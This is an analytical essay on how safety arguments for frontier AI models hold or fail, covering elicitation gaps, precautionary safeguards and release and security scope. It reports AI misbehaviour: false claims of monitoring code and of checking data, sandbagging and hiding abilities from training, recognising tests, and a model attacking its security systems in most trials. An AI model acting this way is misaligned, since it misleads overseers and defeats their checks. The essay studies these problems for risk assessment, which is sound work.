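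Starting with the easiest attacks also assumes that a model that fails at those will fail at harder ones. Models' abilities may be too uneven for that assumption to hold. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 had repeatedly sent a member of staff messages claiming to be monitoring some code changes when nothing was running. The same model, tested without safeguards, reproduced 78.8 percent of the known security flaws in a benchmark of 1,507 tasks at the first attempt. Someone who had seen only the monitoring failure might have badly underestimated the model's hacking ability.

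Clymer and colleagues give several reasons why a model might fail a task after fine-tuning even though it has the ability. It might be able to solve the task in a different way from the human examples. The training process might go wrong, or the examples might be too few or too similar. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training to hide what it can do. This last possibility hardly matters for weak models but becomes harder to dismiss as models improve.

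A stronger model might also think of strategies that the red team missed. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could test how well the model plans and argue that it plans too poorly to do this. But that argument also relies on the model's inability, so the same improvement in the model could invalidate both it and the original argument.

An inability argument can also stop working for a model that hasn't changed, if better scaffolding or fine-tuning uses up buffers like those that Buhl and colleagues describe. Clymer and colleagues note that scaffolding has produced substantial gains in the past, including when researchers began asking models to reason step by step before answering. They advise developers to show that the model is far from being able to do harm. Alternatively, a developer can monitor progress in scaffolding and withdraw the model if necessary, but this works only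 if the weights are secure.

In the invented example from year 1, the frontier was at level 38 and inability arguments covered models up to level 40. Suppose that models become dangerous at level 50, and that developers subtract a margin of 10 levels for what better tools and fine-tuning might add during deployment. If a new fine-tuning method makes gains of 14 levels plausible, inability arguments cover models only up to level 36. They no longer cover the model at level 38, although its weights haven't changed. This is a change in the world, because attackers can now do more with the same model. If the method had existed all along and the testers had neglected it, the change would have been in knowledge.

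### Showing a danger and ruling one out

One clear success is usually enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability. Showing that it lacks one is much harder, because a failure might only mean that the testers used a poor prompt or stopped too soon.

Even repeated failures leave some doubt. If a model has probability *p* of succeeding at each independent attempt, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 percent, testers who try ten times have a 90 percent chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Running more tests wouldn't help much if every attempt had the same flaw, such as a missing tool.

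Between these two results, the developer can neither demonstrate the danger nor rule it out. For example, in one set of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability, the designer chose 0.6 as the score below which Anthropic could rule out that a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, according to Anthropic's February 2026 report. That score didn't show that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic thought it wasn't, but the company could no longer use the test as evidence for that view.

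A developer in the middle state can keep testing, hold the model back, or apply safeguards as if the model were dangerous. The third choice lets the developer release the model without first determining what it can do.

### Safeguards as a precaution

Anthropic took this course with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing severe risks, then required stricter safeguards for any model that reached certain capability thresholds. Anthropic explained that the requirement also applied to any model it had not yet determined to be far enough below them. The stricter standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), required stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights by sophisticated non-state attackers.

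Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's previous model, had not needed ASL-3. Opus 4 did clearly better on key tests, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the standard and applied it as a precaution, without having found that Opus 4 was dangerous. Under the policy, Anthropic needed a strong inability argument to avoid applying ASL-3, and its argument was no longer strong enough.

OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks using software tools. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's equivalent policy, a model counts as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the product could do this, but gave it the High rating anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that the resulting safeguards included training the model to refuse suspicious requests and sending some conversations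 to experts for review. OpenAI later gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating as a precaution.

Neither decision means that a danger was discovered, and the models did not necessarily lose coverage. If the safeguards would have made even a dangerous model acceptable, a safeguards argument could replace the inability argument without a gap. Someone who tracked only whether the frontier was covered would then see no change, and might miss that the reason for its coverage had changed.

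One company can use both kinds of argument at once. In February 2026, Anthropic still applied lighter protections to Claude Sonnet 4, which it considered noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry than Opus 4.6.

Once strong safeguards are in place, the developer has less reason to find out whether it needs them. A year after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether its models could significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. It applied strong safeguards by default and had focused on tests for novel weapons instead of improving its older tests. The grading script for one older test wrongly marked down a model for taking a reasonable approach. Fixing that script would have been a higher priority if Anthropic had still been relying on the inability argument.

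OpenAI spent much less time in the middle state with a model called Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. While testing continued, OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

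OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second benchmark from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In sessions led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. Astra was the first OpenAI model to trigger the tougher safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026).

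The nature of the harm probably explains much of the difference. Experts can let a model break into a browser on their own machine and then report the flaw to the browser's maintainers. In biology, testers have to rely on proxy tasks because they can't let a novice make a pathogen to see whether the model helps. As a result, the middle state can last for years.

### When the tests of AI research stopped working

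Anthropic kept its inability argument for automated research, but the evidence for it changed. The risk is that AI systems could take over enough research and development to speed up technical progress dangerously, especially in AI. In February 2026, the company rated this risk "very low" because of limits on what Opus 4.6 could do. Unlike the argument about sabotage, this one didn't depend on the model's goals or on monitoring.

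Anthropic tested Opus 4's AI research ability with tasks such as training a language model, forecasting a time series and writing a compiler. Opus 4.6 got close to full marks on most of the automated tests. A vastly better model would have done so too, so Anthropic couldn't tell from these tests how much margin was left, if any.

Anthropic relied instead on its survey of 16 staff, who said that the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. METR (2026) published two reviews of this part of the February report, one of the original text and one that allowed for expected corrections. In both, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because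 months of public use had produced no credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

METR's most telling criticism was about the answer options. On the main question, whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, the lowest option was a chance of less than 50 percent. Someone who put the chance at 45 percent would have chosen the same option as someone who put it at 0.1 percent, so even a unanimous result did not rule out a substantial risk. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 percent.

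The original review also identified a mistake in the count. Anthropic had written that no participant thought the model met the threshold, but one participant had never directly answered the question. METR removed this criticism from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR raised two further objections that would apply even to a perfect survey. First, it argued that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the overall direction. Second, it wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR gave a rating of "uncertain" to the claim that a model's inability to fully automate research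 was enough to make the risk low.

The survey gives some support to the worry about partial automation. The median participant estimated that Opus 4.6 had doubled productivity, although METR doubts that people judge such effects well.

By May 2026 Anthropic had stopped reporting the old task results. Its argument now had two parts, which it had first made for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, and its models did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. For Opus 4.8, it supported the second part with examples of poor work drawn from about 5,600 sessions. In one example, Opus 4.8 told a researcher that it had checked which model produced some data, when it had only repeated a guess. Anthropic acknowledged that such examples weren't conclusive, because a model with major weaknesses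 might still accelerate research dramatically.

These premises still concern a limit on capability, but they depend more on judgment than a test score does. According to Axios, Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that it was "less confident" in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The company also saw signs that its models were getting better at automated research. It rated the risk from automated research "low" for Claude Fable 5.1, after rating it "very low" for Opus 4.6 in February. The loss of the tests may explain part of that difference, but the newer model was also more capable.

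### Comparison with a model already covered

Sometimes a developer can avoid testing a model's absolute limits by arguing that it is no more capable than a model that already has a safety argument. Anthropic relied partly on this argument for Claude Opus 5, and also used it for Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote that its conclusions about automated research for Mythos Preview "carry over directly" to Opus 4.8 because Opus 4.8 was less capable, and it didn't survey its staff again.

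Anthropic supported the comparison with an index that combines many capability tests. Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, between Claude Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. The company calculated these scores from 11 tests, compared with 25 for earlier releases.

An overall index can hide a particular strength, so models also have to be compared on each kind of harm. In biology, Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two of the automated risk tests. One tested whether a model could get past the screening that companies use to stop people ordering dangerous genetic material. Opus 4.8 succeeded for 7 out of 10 pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic attributed most of the gap to the faulty grading script, which had penalised Mythos Preview.

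In the second test, the models ranked RNA sequences by how well they would perform. Opus 4.8 gave the better overall ranking. Anthropic pointed out that a real project would develop only the most promising sequences, and added an analysis of the top 5 percent, on which Opus 4.8 did significantly worse. Both explanations are reasonable. But Anthropic added the top 5 percent analysis in response to an awkward result, so it is weaker evidence than if the company had planned it in advance.

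The deployment setting has to match too. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 to the general public, which added two risks that its analysis of Mythos Preview had left out. The model might undermine research at other AI developers, or it might undermine decisions in major governments. Anthropic assessed these risks separately and also checked the new model's tendencies and its skill at acting covertly.

A comparison is weaker than a direct argument because it inherits every flaw in the original argument. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos Preview, it may be wrong about Opus 4.8 for the same reason. Errors can also build up over a series of comparisons. If a model counts as comparable when it is no more than 2 levels above its predecessor, five releases could add 10 levels without anyone making a new argument. Comparing each model with one that the developer has fully tested is safer. Anthropic did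 this in biology, where it had run its full set of tests on Mythos Preview, including trials of how much the model helped people.

A developer can argue that a new model is safe by comparing it with one already argued safe, but only if the new model is no more capable. A company could release ten models this way in a year and be no closer to a safety argument for a more capable one, so counting the models covered would overstate its progress.

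### What replaced the lost premise

Early models could be argued safe mostly because nobody yet knew how to build more dangerous ones. Alignment research deserves neither credit for this nor blame when a more capable model makes the argument fail. It is more useful to ask what, if anything, replaced the premise that the model was unable to do serious harm.

Suppose that in year 2, inability arguments still work for models up to level 40, and newer techniques make it possible to argue that models up to level 55 are safe. The techniques get credit for a model at level 45, but not for one at level 38, which inability arguments already cover. A model at level 60 still can't be argued safe, but the techniques didn't cause that.

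Inability that developers produce on purpose is an exception. Clymer and colleagues describe unlearning, in which developers remove dangerous knowledge from a model and keep checking that it hasn't returned. If a model can't help with bioweapons because of unlearning, that counts as technique progress. So does a better capability test that lets developers show a model is harmless when they couldn't before. In both cases, the technique made a difference that the model's general weakness would not have.

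Anthropic's recommendations for the AI industry allow a developer's first argument about sabotage to rely heavily on capability limits. According to the recommendations, later arguments would probably combine restrictions on what models can access, monitoring, tests showing that models can't do serious damage unnoticed, and evidence that they don't tend to deceive or sabotage. Only the evidence about tendencies is alignment research in the narrow sense. The tests support another inability argument, but about a narrower ability that models might lack for longer.

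The answer differs across the cases above. With Opus 4, much of the safety argument came to depend on outside safeguards, so alignment research gets little credit on the narrow view and more on the broad one. In automated research, Anthropic replaced one kind of evidence of inability with another, and alignment research played no visible part. A developer can also appear to save an inability argument by redefining the threshold, in which case nothing has replaced the premise.

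Astra is a more complicated case because OpenAI had to guard against both malicious users and the model acting on its own. OpenAI limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities, which falls under terms of release, and added monitors that could stop unauthorised actions, which are safeguards. It also trained the model to behave better. In tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. Astra's failure to refuse the other 8.5 percent suggests that OpenAI couldn't have relied on refusals alone.

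To assess the risk that Astra would act on its own, OpenAI set very hard tasks and gave the model an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. Alignment research could produce this kind of result, and OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to several long-running lines of alignment work. But the evidence is again only that a behaviour did not appear in a test. A model that attacked only once in a thousand opportunities could easily pass, and so could one that recognised that it was being tested.

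## When better testing reveals capabilities that were missed

Tests can miss a model's capabilities as easily as they can miss how it would behave. When a better test finds a capability that earlier tests missed, AI can suddenly seem more dangerous even though the models haven't changed. Comparisons of test results from different years therefore need to separate improvements in the models from improvements in the testing.

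### Why a test score is a lower bound

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. A tester can word the prompt better, include solved examples or ask the model to reason step by step. The tester can also provide tools such as a web browser, which let the model do things it can't do by writing text alone. Other options are to allow many attempts or fine-tune the model on examples of the task. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, good elicitation helps evaluators avoid underestimating models.

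Let *S*(*m*, *e*) be the score of model *m* under elicitation method *e*. For a safety argument, what matters is the highest score that anyone in the stated setting could get from the model:

*A*(*m*) = max *S*(*m*, *e*), over all the methods *e* available in that setting.

Testers try only some of those methods, so their best score is a lower bound on *A*(*m*). The difference between the two is the elicitation gap. If testers get a score of 30 and a determined attacker could get 42, the gap is 12.

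This bound applies only to the tasks in the test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that benchmarks can also overestimate what models can do in practice, because benchmark tasks resemble those on which reinforcement learning works well. Tests may underestimate a model's ability when it fails because of a CAPTCHA or a technical fault unrelated to the ability being tested. In a small test, people can clear such obstacles by hand.

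A model might also underperform deliberately. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected now that models more often tell tests from real use.

### Early studies of the gap

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much people could cheaply improve a finished model. They reviewed five kinds of technique: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. To compare them, they estimated how much extra training computation would produce the same improvement. If a model trained with computation *C* performs as well with the technique as a model trained with *C*′ performs without it, the technique's "compute-equivalent gain" is *C*′/*C*.

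Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the computation of the original training. In one case, a small model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem and a second trained model picked the most promising. Together they beat a model that had taken about 26 times as much computation to train.

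Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They have little confidence in any single estimate, partly because researchers may choose benchmarks that make their own technique look good. They advise testers to use the best available techniques, treat the result as a lower bound and leave a safety buffer. Anthropic's policy at the time included such a buffer. A model passed a task if it succeeded 10 percent of the time, and reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

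These estimates couldn't show how close a tester had come to a model's limit, because nobody knew the limit. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by training models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. The model's performance with the password showed how much ability there was to recover.

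Fine-tuning worked well when the researchers had good demonstrations. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Training on demonstrations from one subject often recovered hidden performance in others too.

The method failed in two important cases. Demonstrations from a mediocre model left much of the ability hidden, however many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of a real evaluation, in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Rewarding correct answers without any demonstrations often worked, but it did worse in maths, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward because it was imitating a very weak model. Elicitation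 may therefore be least reliable for models that are better at a task than anyone who could demonstrate it.

Hidden abilities may be harder to find in ordinary models than in the locked models, because the researchers specifically trained the strong behaviour into the locked ones. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. The study also left out gains from tools and scaffolding.

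Outsiders with better scaffolding, more computation or different intuitions about a model may find capabilities its developer missed and exceed the developer's own results. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites several works on this point, including Hofstätter et al. (2025), and recommends that developers publish their scores as lower bounds and disclose how they obtained them.

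### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Many recent measurements vary how much computation a model can use while it works. Evaluators usually count this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the company Irregular gave models much higher token limits than usual. The models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, an average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would have missed abilities that almost any attacker could afford to use.

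In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked beyond cybersecurity. They ran six models on five benchmarks and compared the results at the usual published budgets with those at larger ones.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
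| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Software engineering | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

The two largest gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The software gains are small partly because evaluators already use large budgets on software tasks. The HealthBench gains are small even though its usual budget is tiny, because the models stopped improving early.

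McFadyen and colleagues let the model submit more than one answer and counted a run as successful if any of them was correct. In half the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. How much of the gain matters for a safety argument depends on whether an attacker would get similar feedback. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but a novice trying to make a pathogen may not know which step went wrong.

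The gap also seems to be larger for newer models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's time horizon, here the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. In cybersecurity, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the frontier time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the trend over the past year looked about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. Testing with a small fixed budget can therefore understate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

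METR found a case where extra effort made little difference. Some people suspected that its simple, general-purpose scaffolds were holding models back. *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those scaffolds with Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding products. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code did better than METR's scaffold in 50.7 percent of resamplings of the data, about what chance would produce. For GPT-5, Codex did better in only 14.5 percent of resamplings. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result. So an assessor can't add a standard correction to every old score.

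Academic papers add a different gap, because they often evaluate models that are weaker than the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Where the comparison was possible, the median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best public model of the time on an index of general capability, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The median was only 3.52 points among the 746 papers that stated when the tests took place and had a model on the index, so the size of the lag is uncertain.

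This lag mostly reflects which models researchers choose to test. Gringras and Salahshoor also found that only 21.2 percent of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Without such details, nobody can repeat the old test properly, or tell whether a higher score a year later came from a better model or from a changed setting.

Even a specialist reviewer may have to take some of this on trust. METR's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max Report* concluded that further development would pose low risk if trends held, and based this conclusion partly on what OpenAI had told METR about elicitation.

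### Correcting the record

Suppose that inability arguments work only for models whose real ability is below 40. A developer tests a model, gets a score of 30 and argues that the model is too weak to be dangerous. A year later, a better test gives the same model a score of 42. The model hasn't changed, so the premise that its ability was below 40 was false from the beginning, and the argument was unsound even if it seemed reasonable.

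The record of past coverage then has to be revised downward, unless another sound argument was available at the time, such as one based on safeguards that would have been good enough for a dangerous model. A year without a disaster doesn't make the original argument sound, since it may only mean that nobody tried the better method.

The revision can change how we interpret what happened next. Suppose the developer's next model scores 45 on the old test and 60 on the new one.

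| Tests used | Old model | New model | Apparent change in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test for the old model, new test for the new one | 30, covered | 60, not covered | Lost |
| Old test for both | 30, covered | 45, not covered | Lost |
| New test for both | 42, not covered | 60, not covered | None |

An assessor who saw only the first two rows would probably blame the loss on the new model's greater capability. The third row shows that there was no loss, because inability arguments had never covered the old model.

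How far back to correct the record depends on when attackers could have used the better method. They could often have paid for larger token budgets from the first day, and in those cases the argument was never sound. If the method was invented later, like the new fine-tuning method in the earlier example, coverage ended only when the method appeared, and the earlier record can stand. But an argument that promised safety beyond that point, with no buffer and no plan to withdraw the model, would still have been unsound.

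An assessor should also distinguish a false premise from a poorly supported one. METR doubted Anthropic's evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do, but it didn't show that the model exceeded the limit. When a premise is only in doubt, marking past coverage as uncertain is more accurate than deleting it.

### Rerunning the old model

The remedy is to run the old model again under the new elicitation. Without this, all anyone sees is a rise from 30 to 60, and it is tempting to attribute all 30 points to more capable models. With every combination filled in, the scores are:

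| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30 | 42 |
| New model | 45 | 60 |

How much of the 30-point rise we attribute to better elicitation depends on whether we change the test or the model first. If we change the test first, the old model's score rises from 30 to 42, so elicitation explains 12 points. Switching to the new model then raises the score from 42 to 60, so capability explains 18. If we change the model first, the score rises from 30 to 45, and changing the test then raises it to 60, so capability and elicitation explain 15 points each.

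The two answers differ by 3 points because the better test raises the new model's score by 15 points and the old model's by 12. AISI's finding that newer models benefit more from extra tokens suggests that this will happen often. For measuring how much the models themselves improved, 18 is usually a better answer than the other figure or an average of the two, because the new test comes closer to both models' real ability. The other 12 points are the old test's error in measuring the old model.

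Evaluators have made several comparisons of this kind. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on simulated networks at varying token budgets. The results show how performance changes with newer models at a fixed budget, and with larger budgets for a fixed model. McFadyen and colleagues likewise recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets across a wide range.

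METR has updated its tasks as well as its methods. In a comment on *METR’s preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a METR staff member explains that METR retested the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the updated tasks. It also ran the two new OpenAI models on the original tasks to add them to its existing trend line.

A larger revision followed in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks, moved it to different software and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models. A time horizon here is the length of task that a model completes half the time.

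| | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A version of GPT-4 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |

GPT-5's horizon was about 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old estimates and 59 times as long on the new ones. Comparing GPT-4's old estimate with GPT-5's new one would have given a ratio of 25, which matches neither. METR attributes the changes in the estimates mainly to the new tasks and to chance, so they are weak evidence about elicitation. But they show that a new test can lower an old model's estimated ability. An inability argument about that model would then look stronger, and the record might need correcting upward.

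### When the old model is no longer available

METR left some models out of its revision because they were no longer public. It had run two others, including o1-preview, on the new tasks before they were withdrawn. Evaluators who expect to change their tests can do the same, and a developer that still has a model's weights may be able to rerun it long after public access ends.

If nobody can rerun the old model, an assessor can still run the new model on the old test. In the example, the new model scores 45 on the old test, so better elicitation adds 15 points to its score. If better elicitation would have added between 0 and 15 points to the old model's score, the old model would have scored between 30 and 45 on the new test. Greater capability then accounts for between 15 and 30 points of the rise. The danger level of 40 falls within the old model's range, so the assessor should record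 its past coverage as "unknown".

Testing a similar model from the same period could narrow the range. If one is still available and gains 10 to 14 points from the new elicitation, the old model would probably have scored 40 to 44. That score would be too high to support an inability argument, and it would leave 16 to 20 points to be explained by greater capability. The estimate depends on the two models responding alike, which is far from certain. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, so even the assumption that the newer model gains more can fail in a particular case.

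Detailed records of the old test also help. If the evaluators recorded how the success rate rose with the number of tokens, a later reader can see whether it was still rising at the cutoff. If it was, the published score was probably too low. A success rate that had levelled off is more reassuring, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that a limit on turns or time can cause this artificially. AISI is developing ways to forecast performance at large budgets from runs with smaller budgets, which might eventually make old records more useful.

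METR dealt with its missing models by joining their old estimates to the new ones. The combined trend from 2019 had the same doubling time as before, about 196 days. Joining the estimates is reasonable for a trend over several years, in which horizons grew from seconds to hours. It would be a poor way to decide whether a particular model was below a danger threshold, because a twofold error could reverse the answer.

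### When good research lowers measured coverage

Better evaluation research can make a company's safety record look worse. A team that develops a stronger test may find that several models the company had called safe were never covered by a sound safety argument. If managers reward staff for increasing coverage, that team will appear to have done harm, and the easiest way to improve the figures will be to test less thoroughly.

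The stronger test shows that some safety arguments already had false premises. This lowers the estimate of coverage without changing coverage itself. If an assessor applies the same test to earlier years, those estimates are corrected too, and nobody mistakes the correction for a loss in the year of the discovery.

An exception arises if a research team publishes a new scaffold that attackers could not have built themselves. Davidson and colleagues point out that such enhancements cost little compared with training a model, so many people can afford to apply them. Publication could then make existing models more dangerous in practice, in which case coverage would actually fall.

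Whether a discovery that lowers the measure counts as progress depends on how "progress" is defined. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), like the 2026 edition, counts risk assessment as part of AI safety research. By that standard, finding a missed capability is a research success, and it is valuable if it stops a developer from relying on a false argument. But it isn't technique progress, which requires a gain in coverage. It makes sense to report the two separately, for example as three past arguments withdrawn and no new models covered. Otherwise, the losses revealed by better testing will offset the gains from better safety techniques in the total.

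The same research can produce a gain later. *The Singapore Consensus* describes more precise measurement as a way to reduce the need for large safety margins. Suppose that models become dangerous at level 50 and a developer allows 10 levels for abilities its tests might have missed. The developer can't argue that a model scoring 42 is safe, because it could really be at 52. More thorough testing then raises the model's score to 46, but also gives good evidence that further testing would add at most 3. Although the score has risen, the model's highest plausible level has fallen from 52 to 49, so the developer can now argue that it is safe.

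Such evidence is hard to get, but researchers could adapt Greenblatt and colleagues' method to look for it. They could hide an ability of known strength in similar models and measure how much of it the testers recover. If the testers regularly recovered nearly all of it, a small margin would be easier to defend.

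## When release, security or company policy changes the verdict

A company can change the verdict on a model's safety without changing the model. It can let fewer people use the model, commit to stopping fewer kinds of thieves, or change the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous. The verdict can also change when the company discovers that one of its safeguards was off. All of this happened at Anthropic between May 2025 and August 2026, and the company published enough detail for outsiders to follow.

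### Who can use the model

Anthropic considered eight pathways to catastrophe in its argument about Opus 4.6. Two months later, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered only six for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. It left out the pathways at other AI developers and in major governments because only a small set of customers could use Mythos Preview. Anthropic later had to assess both for Opus 4.8. The August 2026 report also covered models on general release, so it went back to eight pathways, which the blogger Zvi lists in full in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

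The number of pathways depends partly on how each report divides up the danger, so its fall in April and rise in August don't necessarily mean that the danger narrowed and then widened. For example, Anthropic's 2025 pilot report had a separate pathway for leaks that sabotage the developer, which the later lists leave out.

The Mythos Preview update splits the risk on each pathway into two parts: the chance that the model attempts the harm and the chance that the attempt succeeds. If these are *aᵢ* and *sᵢ* for pathway *i*, and the risks are small, the total is roughly

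*a*₁*s*₁ + *a*₂*s*₂ + … + *aₙsₙ*.

Limiting the release removes terms from this sum, while research on a model's goals mainly lowers the values of *a*. As an invented example, suppose the chance of an attempt is 0.1 percent on every pathway, and an attempt succeeds 2 percent of the time on the six internal pathways and 10 percent of the time on the two external ones. The total risk is 0.032 percent with general release and 0.012 percent without it. If the bar is 0.02 percent, the company can argue that the model is safe without general release but not with it. To meet that bar with general release, researchers would have to cut the chance of an attempt on each pathway to about 0.06 percent.

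The six internal pathways remain open no matter how few customers a model has. Anthropic's own staff used Mythos Preview widely, and the company wrote that it couldn't rule out any of the six based only on limits to the model's access. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic expects the near-term risk of sabotage to be greatest for systems that major AI companies use heavily themselves. Keeping a model in-house is therefore least effective against the pathways that most concern Anthropic. It can also leave less evidence for a safety argument. For example, Anthropic had not run its full set of pre-release tests on Model 2, the stronger model it decided not to release.

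Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are close to a controlled comparison because they have identical weights. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, Anthropic kept the model off general release until the extra safeguards for Fable 5 were ready. If a safety argument works for one product and fails for the other, the difference must come from safeguards and access.

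A limited release also has to be limited in practice. In April 2026, an outsider's tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for using models through software. For about two weeks, the key gave unapproved users access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and nobody took the model's weights.

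### Who might steal it

A safeguards argument depends on keeping the weights secure. For instance, a thief who took the weights of Fable 5 would have Mythos 5. An inability argument depends less on security, since it assumes that anyone could have the model. No company can stop every thief, so anyone making a safeguards argument has to state which thieves its security premise covers.

Anthropic changed this premise on 14 May 2025, the same month it first applied its ASL-3 protections. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded every sophisticated insider and every insider working for a state. It still covered hacktivists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams, other employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods.

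Anthropic justified the change by the threats it had in mind. In its main scenario for biological weapons, many people get access to an unguarded model, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that reliably gets round the safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. For automated AI research, it mostly worried that a model would commit sabotage from inside the company. These reasons are sensible, but the change made the standard easier to meet just when Anthropic needed to meet it.

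How a security policy defines attackers matters as much as the security measures themselves. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the corporate espionage teams covered by those commitments include those of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Suppose a company like these stores a copy of the model's weights, and one of its engineers decides to steal it. The safety argument has to show that the theft would fail if the engineer counts as a corporate spy, but not if the engineer counts as a sophisticated insider.

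For example, suppose a model has a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe while its safeguards hold, and a 2 percent chance if someone steals it. With a 5 percent chance of theft, the total risk is about 0.11 percent, just over a threshold of 0.1 percent. If insiders account for three of those five percentage points and the company declares them out of scope, the risk in its argument falls to about 0.05 percent, even though the weights are no harder to steal.

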